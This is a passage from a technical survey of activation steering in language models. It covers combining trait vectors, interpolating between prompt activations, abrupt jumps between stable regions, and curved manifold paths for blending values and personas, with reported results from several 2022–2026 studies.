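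The shared axes seem to matter. Ghasemi and colleagues compared ORBIT with six simpler ways of combining a separate rotation for each trait. When targeting empathy and sycophancy, all six left sycophancy at about 2 out of 10, while ORBIT raised it from 1.9 to 3.4 and empathy from 6.8 to 8.8. ORBIT can also raise one trait while lowering another. In one test, it raised casualness from 1.5 to 8.2 and reduced expert tone from 7.3 to 1.4, although coherence fell from 95 to 84.

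These changes are strong, and ORBIT has no obvious setting for moderate ones. It always rotates fully to the target direction, and the weights are computed from the activation rather than chosen by the user. A token that already points slightly towards a trait gets no push, even if the user wants more of that trait. Adjusting the extra push might give intermediate results, but in the experiments it was tuned to produce strong traits in coherent text.

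### Setting a level for each trait

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, propose a method that suits intermediate settings better. Instead of adding a fixed push, the program moves each activation to a chosen level along a vector of length 1:

new activation = old activation + (target level − current level) × vector

This formula raises activations below the target and lowers those above it, whereas activation capping only raises those below a minimum. A setting of −1 stands for the average of examples without the trait, 1 for the average of examples with it, and 0 for the midpoint. In practice, the researchers first find the range over which the trait responds to steering, then set −1 and 1 to its ends. For power-seeking, this range was about −0.6 to 0.5 in the vector's original units.

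When two vectors overlap and a program sets the traits one after the other, only the trait it sets last ends at its target level. Suppose the cosine is 0.6, as before, and both levels start at 0 and should reach 1. Setting warmth to 1 also raises humour to 0.6. Adding the remaining 0.4 of humour then raises warmth to 1.24.

Ogasawara and colleagues solve this by describing the activation in new coordinates:

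activation = z₁ × vector 1 + z₂ × vector 2 + remainder

The program sets z₁ and z₂ together and leaves the remainder unchanged, so order no longer matters. The researchers call this orthogonalising because each trait gets its own coordinate. But in their formula, adding 1 to z₁ is the same as adding vector 1 in the ordinary way, so the coordinates change the outcome only when the program sets them to specific levels or rescales its steps.

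They tested this on traits such as seeking power, seeking wealth and coordinating with other AI systems. They moved one trait's setting from −1 to 1 while holding a second at −1 or 1, and measured how much the behaviour changed. In the multiple-choice tests, they measured behaviour as the difference in logits between the answer that shows the trait and the one that doesn't. In the written test, a judge model scored the trait from 0 to 10. Larger numbers mean more control, and all figures are averages over pairs of similar traits.

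| Test | Second trait | Adding vectors | Setting levels in turn | Setting levels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Llama 2 7B, written replies | −1 | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Llama 2 7B, written replies | 1 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3 8B, multiple choice | −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
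| Qwen3 8B, multiple choice | 1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In the first test, most of the improvement came from setting levels instead of adding vectors, and the new coordinates contributed between 0 and 0.47. In written replies, setting levels one at a time gave almost no control, and only the version with new coordinates beat plain addition. In Qwen3 8B, that version beat plain addition in one condition and did worse in the other. On questions about truthfulness, toxicity and bias, setting levels one at a time did slightly better than setting them together. The method is promising, but how much orthogonalising helps depends on the model and the test.

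The vectors for coordination and power-seeking had a cosine of 0.87 and interfered with each other. With plain addition, moving the coordination setting from −1 to 1 changed the score by 0.60 when power-seeking was at −1 and by 1.80, three times as much, when it was at 1. When the levels were set together, the changes were 1.97 and 2.57, so the effect of the coordination setting still depended on the power-seeking setting, but much less.

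Ogasawara and colleagues varied both settings in small steps, so their study comes closest of these to testing intermediate combinations. But an intermediate logit difference on a multiple-choice question would produce mixed behaviour. It is still an open question whether a written reply can be moderately warm and slightly humorous at once.

### When two traits resist separation

Writing behaviour vectors in new coordinates can't separate traits that the rest of the model still links. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B warm but not sycophantic, as a good therapist would be. The table shows how often the model favoured the sycophantic answer on one set of questions and the warm answer on another.

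| Steering | Sycophantic answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, adding vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, setting levels together | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Reducing sycophancy made the model much colder, and adding the warmth vector barely helped. Setting the levels together recovered some warmth, but the model was still colder than without steering. Adding warmth had a less visible effect on sycophancy, perhaps because sycophancy was already so high that it could hardly rise.

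Ogasawara and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training language models to be warm can make them more sycophantic. In Llama 2's activations, cold replies remained close to sycophantic ones even after orthogonalising, and few examples were both warm and free of sycophancy. The researchers had written their warmth examples to change only the tone, not the substance, but this did not fully separate the two traits. They suggest that better examples, non-linear methods or steering at several layers might help.

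## Moving in a straight line between the activations of two prompts

A steering vector is added to whatever activations the current prompt produces, so the same strength can undershoot on one prompt and overshoot on another. Replacing the model's activations with a weighted average of stored activations from two prompts avoids this problem.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on prompt A and store the activation at one layer and one token, usually the last token of the prompt.
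2. Do the same for prompt B.
3. Run the model on prompt A again, but at that layer and token replace the activation with (1 − α) × A + α × B.
4. Let the remaining layers process the blend, and record the output.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many values of α between 0 and 1.

If the prompts are identical up to their last token, α = 1 gives exactly the output of prompt B, because the earlier tokens have the same activations in both runs. If the prompts are unrelated, the later layers can still use the activations of prompt A's earlier tokens. The output at α = 1 then depends on both B's last token and A's context, and neither prompt would produce it alone.

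### Early blends of whole sentences

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, blended vectors that each made GPT-2 write one particular sentence. They created each vector from random numbers instead of recording it from a prompt. They adjusted the numbers by gradient descent, in repeated small corrections, until adding the vector to the model's activations made the target sentence as probable as possible. With the vector added in the middle layers, the smallest GPT-2 model reproduced almost every sentence word for word.

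They then moved between the vectors of two restaurant reviews in steps of 0.1. The first review said that everything was hot and good, and the second that a turkey sandwich was "kinda blah". From 0 to 0.3 the model wrote the first review unchanged, and from 0.8 to 1 it wrote the second. At 0.4 and 0.5 it dropped the word "hot". At 0.7 it wrote that the turkey sandwich was "pretty darn good", which combines the subject of one review with the opinion of the other.

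A second pair went from praise for a restaurant's food to a remark about being too young to know better. At 0.3 and 0.4 the output was only "four years ago", and at 0.5 it was "when you're young". The researchers point out that most of the outputs were well formed and changed step by step, but they published only these two pairs and judged the outputs by eye. Greedy decoding also hides small changes in the probabilities.

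*Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5* (2023) describes blends of activations recorded from real inputs. The models were small versions of FLAN-T5, which has one set of layers for reading the input (the encoder) and another for writing the output (the decoder). One model was trained to describe how a person would feel in a given situation. Each blend was the first input's activations plus m times the second input's. This sum points in the same direction as a weighted average with α = m ÷ (1 + m), so m = 1 corresponds to the midpoint and m = 10 to an α of about 0.91.

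At a multiple of 1, blending "winning a poetry competition" with "breaking a leg" produced a description of pain, surprise and triumph at overcoming a challenge. Other midpoints were less successful. A blend of creating a painting and tripping while jogging mentioned only accomplishment and satisfaction. In a second model, trained to list ingredients, a blend of a ham sandwich and a cheese sandwich contained neither ham nor cheese. Blending early in the encoder was more likely to produce odd combinations, and blending in the decoder often produced ungrammatical text. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that one output can combine two inputs, but not how often this happens.

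### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured the whole line between two activations. They used two families of open models, OLMo (1 and 7 billion weights) and Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). They blended the activations of the last token after the first layer, at 50 evenly spaced values of α, and recorded the vector that came out of the last layer. Their measure of change was:

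d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Here F(X) is the last layer's output when X replaces the activation after the first layer, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The expression A + α(B − A) equals the weighted average. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives a relative distance that is 0 at A and 1 at B.

The first prompt pairs were hand-written and differed only in the last word. In one pair, a sentence about a house at the end of a street ended in either "was very" or "was in". The most likely next words were "quiet" and "a", respectively. As α increased, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference between the two predicted words' logits followed much the same curve, so the jump affects what the model would write.

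For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, where moving the activation has little effect on the output. On this reading, dissimilar prompts lie in different regions separated by a boundary, while similar prompts probably share a region. Similar and dissimilar pairs differed less in the larger Qwen2 models, possibly because more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. Choosing endpoints with similar meanings may therefore be less of a safeguard against abrupt changes in a large model.

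A broader test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve again had a flat stretch, a jump and another flat stretch. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, though this sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-weight OLMo model than in the 7-billion-weight one. Models with random, untrained weights gave almost straight curves, so the jumps are learned.

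Plots of a flat slice through three activations showed the same development. In an untrained model, the output changed gradually across the slice. Later in training, the slice divided into areas of nearly constant output with increasingly sharp borders, and some areas appeared to split in two.

Janiak and colleagues report similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models. Gemma was an exception, but they do not explain why or describe its curves.

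### What a jump does to the midpoint

In the earlier example of two possible tokens, the second token's logit is 4 below the first's at one endpoint and 4 above it at the other. The table compares the second token's probability when the logits change evenly with its probability under a hypothetical jump, where the logits make four fifths of their change between α = 0.45 and 0.55.

| α | Share of the logit change, with a jump | Probability with even change | Probability with a jump |
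|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.45 | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 90% | 60% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 98% |

With the jump, a user who sets α to 0.25 gets the first behaviour almost unchanged. Only a narrow range of settings gives an intermediate probability, and a slight change in α or the prompt could move the output to either behaviour. If the jump comes at 0.4 for one prompt and 0.6 for another, fixing α at 0.5 gives the second behaviour on one and the first on the other. The behaviour is then mixed across prompts, even though every activation is exactly halfway between its endpoints.

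The experiment does not show that this happens with opposed instructions such as "be generous" and "be selfish". It changed the activation of one token, mostly after the first layer, and measured only the prediction that followed. A character description affects the activations of many tokens, and a reply requires hundreds of predictions. The passages in each of the 1,000 pairs were also unrelated, whereas opposed instructions usually share a subject and most of their wording.

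The shape of the curves also depends on the layer. When Janiak and colleagues blended the activations after the seventh of Qwen2-1.5B's 28 layers, the curves were smoother but still jumped clearly near the middle.

### How the jump builds up through the layers

Measurements inside GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, help explain why blending at a later layer gives a smoother curve. When two activations are blended at an early layer, the curve's flat stretches become flatter and its jump steeper with each layer that follows. Blending later leaves fewer layers to sharpen the curve. When the number of layers between blending and measuring is held constant, the sharpening occurs throughout the model but is somewhat stronger in the early layers.

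A simple rule shows how mild sharpening can accumulate over layers. Suppose a blend's distances from A and B are in the ratio 4 to 6, which puts it 40% of the way from A to B, and each layer squares that ratio. After one layer the ratio is 16 to 36, so the blend is 31% of the way to B. It is 16% of the way after two layers and 4% after three. A blend at exactly 50% stays there, but one at 49% gets close to A after enough layers. Real layers are less regular, but they similarly pull most blends towards one endpoint or the other.

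To test whether the attention or feedforward parts of the layers cause the jump, one can freeze a part's output at its average over all values of α, so that it no longer responds to the blend. In GPT-2 Large, freezing the attention outputs changes the curves only slightly, but freezing the feedforward outputs removes the flat stretches completely. The feedforward parts are also most sensitive to small changes at the values of α where the jump occurs.

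Two other explanations for the jumps seem less likely. The jumps appeared even though these blends turned gradually from one direction to the other and their length changed evenly between the endpoints. This makes it less likely that the cause is the shortening that usually comes with a straight-line average. The jumps also appeared in a version of GPT-2 Large without the usual rescaling of vectors before each layer's calculations, which makes the rescaling a less likely cause. But that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so it may have inherited the jumps from its original training. The measurements cover a single older model and a few example pairs, so the roles of the attention and feedforward parts could differ in other models or for other prompts.

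### Error correction and artificial activations

Stable regions might exist because they protect the model from its own noise. The directions of different concepts overlap, so activating one concept slightly activates others. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, propose that models suppress these small unintended signals, which would otherwise build up from layer to layer. If so, a small change to an activation should have little effect until it passes some threshold.

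They tested this in GPT-2 Small by turning activations in random directions. When they started from an activation produced from real text, the model's predictions hardly changed until the activation had turned by about 40°. When they started from random vectors with the same average and pattern of variation as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately. The flat stretches therefore surround the activations that text produces and do not fill the whole space.

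This fits the error-correction idea but doesn't prove it. Heimersheim and Mendel point out that the result may only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely when its activations are unlike those from ordinary text. They also found that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this finding because a different comparison might explain much of it.

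A blend of two activations consists of recognisable parts that the model might never combine by itself. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, studied other artificial activations of this kind. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a small number of components, and replaced each component of a real activation with another that occurs about equally often. In a more careful version, they also preserved the angles between the strongest component and the rest.

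They then moved real activations towards each type of target and noted the distance at which the output changed fastest, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Target | Average distance to the steepest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Artificial, with angles preserved | 21.7 |
| Artificial, matched only on how common the components are | 24.8 |
| Random vector | 26.2 |

The more carefully constructed artificial activations therefore worked almost as well as real ones when used as targets. Part of their advantage over the simpler ones came from being closer to the starting point. But both kinds of artificial activation had weaker flat stretches around them than real activations did when used as starting points.

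The experiments did not include averages of two prompts' activations, but a small disturbance, such as a change of wording elsewhere in the prompt, may likewise affect the output more at the midpoint than at either endpoint.

### Blending two tasks

Some intermediate activations occur naturally. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave Llama-3 8B prompts containing examples of a task, such as translating numbers into German, and recorded an activation that represents the task. Prompts that mixed examples of two tasks produced activations roughly on the line between the activations for the two separate tasks, at least in a two-dimensional projection.

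They then put weighted averages of two stored activations into the model. In one test, the input was two numbers, and the tasks were to copy the first or the second. At intermediate coefficients, both correct answers received some probability on average over 100 inputs. The probabilities followed the coefficient less evenly than when they varied the proportion of examples in the prompt, and more probability went to irrelevant outputs. When the tasks were translation into German and into Italian, irrelevant outputs together received a large share of the probability, although the two correct translations usually remained the most likely individual answers.

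This is mixed behaviour, since a sampled answer copies one number or the other. Because the curves are averages, they could also look gradual if each input switched abruptly at a different coefficient. Xiong and colleagues also describe "generation collapse" in longer outputs, where the model tends to continue with a single task after the first token. Similarly, when two prompts' predictions are mixed, the first words can commit the reply to one prompt.

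Experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest that an activation might lie between two tasks when the prompt fits both. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained models on artificial data such as rolls of several biased dice. The model had to infer from earlier rolls which die was being rolled. Its activations were close to weighted averages of one vector per die, and each die's weight approximated its probability given the rolls so far.

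If one die shows a six half of the time and another shows it a tenth of the time, a model that assigns equal probability to each die being in use should give a six a 30% probability. The midpoint activation then represents uncertainty about which die is in use, not a third die with intermediate odds. Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two more transformer layers are enough to turn such an activation into the correct mixture of predictions. They also report that, in a chat model, analogous weights for different personas changed with the evidence in the conversation.

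These results are compatible with the sudden jumps in OLMo and Qwen2. The dice models learned a task in which mixing predictions is the right response to uncertainty, and their intermediate activations came from real inputs. Blending the activations of two finished prompts may produce activations that the model never had a reason to learn to handle. Even if a chat model treated the midpoint between "generous" and "selfish" as uncertainty about which character to play, the first decision it sampled could commit it to one of them.

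### Blending two characters

Tests on text written by chat models are recent, and the models had no more than 8 billion weights. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) blended a different kind of activation, the key-value cache. This cache holds two vectors for each token, a key and a value, from the attention part of every layer. Later tokens use them to retrieve information from that token. Blending the cache can influence a reply for longer than a single edit to the residual stream. In a separate test, pushes to one late layer's activations were almost completely cancelled at the next token.

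The first character was a terse emergency nurse, and the second was an anxious coding bootcamp graduate new to tech. Both answered a question about a dead sourdough starter. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 50 tokens as the nurse, the program blended the model's cache in layers 9 to 20 with a cache from the beginner's answer. The researchers counted expressions typical of the beginner, such as "um" and "oh no", in ten replies per setting. They also measured how much more the stored values resembled the beginner's than the nurse's.

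| Coefficient | Resemblance to the beginner's values | Typical expressions per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 15.5 |

At the midpoint, the resemblance had reached 73% of its final value, but the count of expressions had reached only 21% of its own. An internal measurement would therefore have overstated how much the text had changed. The count at 0.25 is close to zero, since ten replies of this length contain only a few hundred words.

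Sun and colleagues describe the response as graded, meaning that it rises with the coefficient, but mixed behaviour could produce the same averages. The expressions are also a poor measure of character, because a model whose text is breaking down may stammer too. The cache from the beginner's answer contained traces of the words already used, so the blend may have transferred some wording along with the personality.

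The choice of layers had a large effect at full replacement. Replacing the cache in layers 1 to 8 transferred almost none of the beginner's expressions. Replacing it in layers 21 to 31 transferred many but produced the most repetitive text. Replacing it in every layer gave the highest count, 24.8, but the text also repeated phrases such as "three months" over and over. The study covers one question and two characters that the researchers chose because they were unusually far apart, so other pairs may respond differently.

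In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested many more pairs and longer conversations in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each of about 2,000 characters, they averaged the activations from 40 replies and subtracted the average without a character. They then took ten intermediate points on the straight line between two of the resulting vectors, added each one to the model's activations at a middle layer, and generated at least 20 turns of dialogue.

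They also measured the Big Five traits at each point and checked whether each step moved every trait towards its value at the second endpoint. On the 50 pairs for which they expected a straight line to work worst, only 52% of the changes went the right way in Llama, 49% in Qwen and 47% in Mistral, which is close to chance. Random fluctuations in the text could explain this, but so could long stretches where a trait hardly changes and measurement noise determines the direction of each small step. The researchers report that scores for individual traits along straight lines sometimes levelled off or swung back and forth.

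Straight lines did better on pairs of characters that the researchers expected to be easy, performing about as well there as curved paths that follow natural activations. How well a midpoint works therefore depends on the pair. Three people rated the dialogues for naturalness, and those from straight lines averaged 3.41 out of 5. An intermediate point can evidently produce readable dialogue even when the traits do not change steadily along the line.

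## Following curved paths through activation space

The activations a model computes for ordinary inputs lie near the activation manifold, a line or surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. This manifold may be curved. A straight line between two points on a curved manifold passes through regions where ordinary activations rarely lie, much as a tunnel between two cities leaves the surface of the Earth, and this may make the results of interpolation uneven. Curved steering follows the manifold instead.

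### Seven weekdays on a circle

Suppose the activations for the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and we want the point halfway from Monday to Thursday, which falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. The midpoint of the straight line is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle, while the midpoint of the arc is 1 from the centre. The table shows the distance from each midpoint to each day. The last two columns use an invented rule that a day's probability falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 0.25 of distance.

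| Days | Distance from line's midpoint | Distance from arc's midpoint | Combined probability, line | Combined probability, arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, Wednesday | 0.81 | 0.45 | 54% | 96% |
| Monday, Thursday | 0.97 | 1.25 | 27% | 4% |
| Friday, Sunday | 1.15 | 1.80 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Saturday | 1.22 | 2.00 | 5% | 0.1% |

Tuesday and Wednesday are only slightly closer to the midpoint of the straight line than Monday and Thursday are, so no day stands out. Nearly a fifth of the answers would fall outside Monday to Thursday. On the arc, almost every answer is Tuesday or Wednesday. The model still has to pick one of the two, but either is an intermediate value.

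### Fitting a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, along with similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. They fitted the curves in four steps:

1. Record the activations at layer 28 of 32, and keep only the 64 directions along which they vary most.
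2. Average the activations of all questions that have the same answer, which gives one point per day.
3. Draw a smooth curve through these points in their known order.
4. Fit a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, average the probabilities of the seven days, plus one category for all other tokens, and take square roots before fitting. The square roots make ordinary distance a good measure of how much two distributions differ.

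The straight path is the usual weighted average of the two activations. The curved path averages their positions on the curve instead:

blend = point on the curve at [(1 − α) × first position + α × second position]

If Monday is at position 0 on the curve and Thursday at position 3, an α of 0.5 gives position 1.5, and the program looks up the activation there.

The curves fitted to the activations and to the outputs had much the same shape. The weekdays formed a loop in both. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched the output curve less well, correlating at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

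### How natural the outputs are

For every pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the straight path and 50 along the curved one, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. They then measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

distance = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

Here p and q are the probabilities that two distributions give to each answer. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical. The table shows the total departure along each path, so lower numbers mean more natural outputs.

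| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path departed 2.8 times as far as the curved path. The curved path moved probability from each value to the next in order. The straight path made probability jump between values that are not neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day or month. These jumps resemble the ones between stable regions, but both paths used the same model, layer and endpoints, so the difference comes from the route.

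The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose a series of outputs along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce them, and checked how closely those activations followed the activation curve. A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The activations scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. The match was much looser for ages, where the activations scored 0.47 and straight lines scored 0.24.

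In a further experiment, the researchers placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring words, from which it worked out the layout. They then fitted a surface with two coordinates to the activations. Straight paths through activation space jumped across the grid, but moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the reverse. Sums of behaviour vectors often fail to give this kind of independent control, though a position on a grid is much simpler than a combination of traits.

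The same thing happened in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car on a hill. Halfway along a straight path through activation space, the predicted car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, and then it jumped to its final position. Along the curved path, the predicted car drove up the hill.

### The right average with the wrong spread

A midpoint can have exactly the right average and still be wrong. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, for example one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that curve.

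The researchers recorded activations for lists with means from 300 to 700, always with a standard deviation of 100. They then moved activations from lists with a mean of 300 in a straight line towards the average activation for 700. When the mean of the model's output passed 500, the standard deviation was much too high. Moving the activations along a curve through the average activations for the intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

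For comparison, tossing a coin to choose which endpoint distribution to sample from would also give a mean of 500, with a standard deviation of about 224. Anyone who checked only the mean would accept either result. Mixing predictions could in principle do better, because the log average of two exact bell curves with means of 300 and 700 and equal spreads is a bell curve with a mean of 500 and the same spread.

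Ordinary text can also produce a wide spread when the evidence conflicts, so a wide spread doesn't always indicate an artificial state. When a list switched partway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's mean adapted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The midpoint of a straight path may therefore represent uncertainty between 300 and 700 rather than an estimate of 500, much as a midpoint can represent uncertainty about which of two dice is in use. Whether the midpoint's output counts as unnatural depends on which natural outputs we compare it with.

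Sarfati and colleagues also fitted a curve for the spread, using lists with a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200. They tried to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and spread by adding a move along one curve to a move along the other, but the predictions did not match the real activations. Curves therefore don't solve the problem of combining two settings, which may need a surface fitted to both at once, as in the grid task.

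### Learning a path without labels

Fitting the weekday curve requires knowing each question's answer and the order of the answers. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to find a path without using either. They trained a small network to convert each activation into a few numbers, so that the distance between two activations' numbers matches how much the model's outputs differ. A search then starts from the straight line and adjusts 50 steps until the path is as short as possible by this measure. The method still needs a list of the possible answers, such as the names of the seven days.

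They tested it on the same four tasks and re-ran the two earlier kinds of path for comparison. The figures again measure how far outputs depart from natural ones, but on a different scale from the earlier figures.

| Task | Straight path | Fitted curve | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
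| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

The learned path was the most natural for weekdays and months and the least natural for letters and ages. Only 14% of the intermediate ages became the model's most likely answer at some point along the learned path, compared with 95% for the fitted curve. This is a serious failure for someone who wants intermediate values, even though the learned path reached its endpoint more reliably than the others.

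More surprisingly, the fitted curve was hardly better than the straight line in this re-run, and on two tasks it was slightly worse. Neither path steered the model well. On the weekday task, a weekday was the most likely next token at only about 4% to 5% of the points on either path, and the final point produced the right day for 29% of pairs.

Oozeer and colleagues attribute this to how the program inserted the activations. For the straight and fitted paths, it replaced the activation only along the 64 main directions and kept the rest from the original prompt, while for the learned path it replaced all 4,096 numbers. Learned paths limited to 64 directions hardly moved the model either. The study did not test a straight path that replaced all 4,096 numbers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on weekdays comes from the shape of the path. The 2.8-fold advantage found by Wurgaft and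 colleagues may therefore depend on details of the procedure.

Each task used about 1,000 prompts, though the weekday prompts were only 49 questions, each phrased 21 ways. Finding one path took about 30 seconds. Calculating the output differences exactly, without the small network, took about three minutes and gave practically the same paths on weekdays.

### Do character traits have an order to follow?

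Unlike weekdays, generosity has no list of values in a known order, and it shows over hundreds of words of a reply rather than in a one-word answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test abstract behaviours such as refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, and that their method may need changes to handle them.

Emotions are a partial exception, because psychologists have long rated them by how pleasant and how intense they are. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering vectors for emotions form a rough circle when arranged by these two ratings. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a V shape instead, with pleasant emotions on one arm, unpleasant ones on the other and neutral where the arms meet.

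Either shape could make a straight line miss the intended middle. Suppose joy is at (1, 1), anger at (−1, 1) and neutral at (0, 0), where the first number is pleasantness and the second is intensity. The midpoint between joy and anger is (0, 1), which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant but still intense. A path from joy to anger would have to go down one arm of the V and up the other to pass through a calm, neutral tone.

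Where no order exists, a researcher can create one by prompting for intermediate levels. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, did this with models that generate images from text. For curly hair, they used the five descriptions straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. Pushing along the straight direction between the extremes left the hair unchanged for a while and then switched it to the other extreme. They therefore fitted a curve through all five levels and steered with the formula:

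new activation = old activation + curve(position + α) − curve(position)

The program estimates the position from the current activation. If the curve is straight, the formula reduces to adding α times a fixed vector. The curved version changed the images more gradually and brought them closer to images generated directly from the five descriptions. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of images fell from 47.9 to 28.6.

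Applying this to a chat model would mean asking it for responses at, say, five levels of warmth and fitting a curve through the resulting activations. But language models often space requested levels unevenly, and a curve fitted to those responses would have the same uneven spacing.

### A path through other characters

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu and colleagues avoid the need for an order by building paths through many intermediate characters. They link each of about 2,000 characters to those with the most similar activations, find the shortest chain of links between two characters, and smooth it into a curve. They count a step as longer if it goes in a direction in which characters rarely differ. They estimate that the characters vary along 15 to 23 independent dimensions, compared with five in the Big Five model of personality.

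Straight lines had moved the Big Five traits in the right direction only about half of the time on the 50 hardest pairs. The curved paths did better:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the right direction, straight | 52% | 49% | 47% |
| Changes in the right direction, curved | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| Similarity between replies, straight | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
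| Similarity between replies, curved | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Human raters also found the dialogues more natural, at 3.82 out of 5 compared with 3.41. This is the best evidence that curved paths help with characters as well as weekdays. Still, about a third of the changes went in the wrong direction. The similarity score measures how alike the replies at one setting are, so a character that keeps repeating itself would also score well. The trait scores don't show whether individual replies were moderate.

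Using other characters as intermediate points on the path could also give the midpoint qualities that neither endpoint has. For example, the path from a shy librarian to an outgoing salesman might run close to a cheerful nurse.

Recording the activations took about 45 minutes per model on a machine with four high-end graphics processors, and calculating the distances took another 15. After that, finding a path takes less than a millisecond. Producing the data takes more work, because 2,000 characters each answer 40 questions, which makes 80,000 replies.

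### Curved steering from two sets of examples

Curveball steering (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) needs only examples with and without the behaviour, like an ordinary steering vector. It describes activations with new coordinates based on products of up to two or three of the original numbers. A curved path can become straight in these coordinates. For each token, the method converts the activation to the new coordinates, adds a multiple of the difference between the averages of the two sets of examples, and converts the result back. It then restores whatever part of the activation the new coordinates couldn't represent.

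The table shows each method's increase over no steering. For the first four behaviours, this is the increase in the probability of the matching multiple-choice answer, in percentage points. For the others, it is the increase in a judge model's score out of 100 for written replies.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5 mini, curved | Phi-3.5 mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
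| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curved steering won seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but on written replies it won only three of the eight and tied one. The straight vector barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers, so the large gaps there may be partly due to a weak baseline. On humour, curved steering did worse in both models.

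These figures measure how far a method can push a behaviour, but not whether half the push gives half the behaviour, so they don't show whether curved paths have better midpoints.

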